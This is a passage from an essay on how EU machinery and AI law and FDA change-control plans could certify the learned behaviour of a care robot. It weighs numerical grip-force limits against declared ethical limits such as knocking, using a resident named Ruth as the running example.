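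The grip seems simpler because its limits are numerical. If the manufacturer has tested the robot across the whole range from 10 to 30 newtons, and a fixed limiter enforces the maximum, the robot can learn freely within that range. The control system should make a grip of 35 newtons impossible. If one occurs, the manufacturer has to correct, withdraw or recall the robot, which matters more than reassessing it.

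A single range of grip force may be too wide for Ruth, since 28 newtons might be harmless to most residents but bruise her if she takes blood thinners. Another problem arises if the manufacturer decides a year after sale to raise the maximum to 40 newtons. The test in the AI Act is whether the provider planned the change at the first assessment, but the Machinery Regulation's definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen or planned it. A manufacturer might argue that its own update is planned by definition. An authority should reject that reading because it would largely defeat the purpose of the rule.

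Someone also has to notice what the robot has learned. The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to test samples of their products on the market and keep a register of complaints, but only when the risks make this appropriate. Testing a new robot would not show what Ruth's robot has learned to do in the mornings. Monitoring of the kind required by Article 72 of the AI Act would be better, but a plan that counts bruises and emergency stops and leaves out entries without a knock would miss a robot that has learned to walk in unannounced.

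American law offers a more detailed version of the same compromise for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission to the FDA. For a rehabilitation robot that learns how hard to grip, the plan would state the permitted range and also the test that each new setting must pass before the robot uses it on a patient. The AI Act's similar requirement to document how a system will remain compliant is less detailed. However, the FDA assesses whether a device stays safe and effective, so a plan would not normally cover whether the robot knocks before entering a room.

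### Whether conduct can have declared limits

The best argument for certifying limits is that human carers are already regulated this way. A regulator checks a nurse's training and sets rules she must not break. It doesn't approve each thing she learns about a patient, and nobody would want it to review something like Ruth's preference for having the curtains opened before anyone speaks to her.

Many ethical limits are also as easy to state as a maximum force. A manufacturer can require the robot to knock before every entry, stay out of the bathroom and let go when a resident pulls away. Testers can check each of these limits before sale, and the robot can still learn when to visit and what to talk about. The test results also remain valid after any update that cannot alter the limits.

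The best argument against relying on declared ranges is that conduct has no scale like force. If a robot holds Ruth securely at 10 newtons and doesn't hurt her at 30, a tester can reasonably expect 20 to be fine. A tester can't judge the cases between good and bad manners this way, and several permitted actions can be terrible in combination. Suppose the robot knocks at 6.30, waits two seconds, goes in, says "time to get up" three times and takes Ruth's arm at 25 newtons. Each step might be within its declared range. But if Ruth is frightened and saying no, the robot is pulling her out of bed against her will, even though its force sensor gives the same reading as it did yesterday, when the same grip steadied her.

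A defender of limits can rightly answer that the manufacturer should test combinations and add a rule to stop when a resident resists. Doing so would deal with this case if the robot can recognise resistance. Trials in real care homes would help find other combinations, and the Council of the European Union's text lets member states allow such trials for high-risk AI in machinery. Designers still have to foresee the kinds of harm that need a limit, but this is much easier than foreseeing every situation.

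Limits are less effective at preventing conduct that is merely tactless. A range that allows a third reminder to get up, for residents who like one, also allows the robot to nag Ruth, and if the relationship claim is true, nobody could know before the robot arrived whether she would mind. This is only a weak objection to the legal compromise, because no other method of certification could establish tact before sale either.

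The more serious objection is that the manufacturer declares the limits and has a commercial reason to make them wide. Neither law obliges it to ask residents, and for ordinary care robots the limits the law clearly requires are about injury. One manufacturer can include knocking in the robot's defined task while another leaves it out, and both can give their robots the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU law. Manufacturers can therefore set at least some limits on ethical conduct, but the Machinery Regulation does not clearly require anyone to do so. Until the Commission's new requirements arrive, a care home that wants its robot to knock every morning would do well to put that in the purchase contract.
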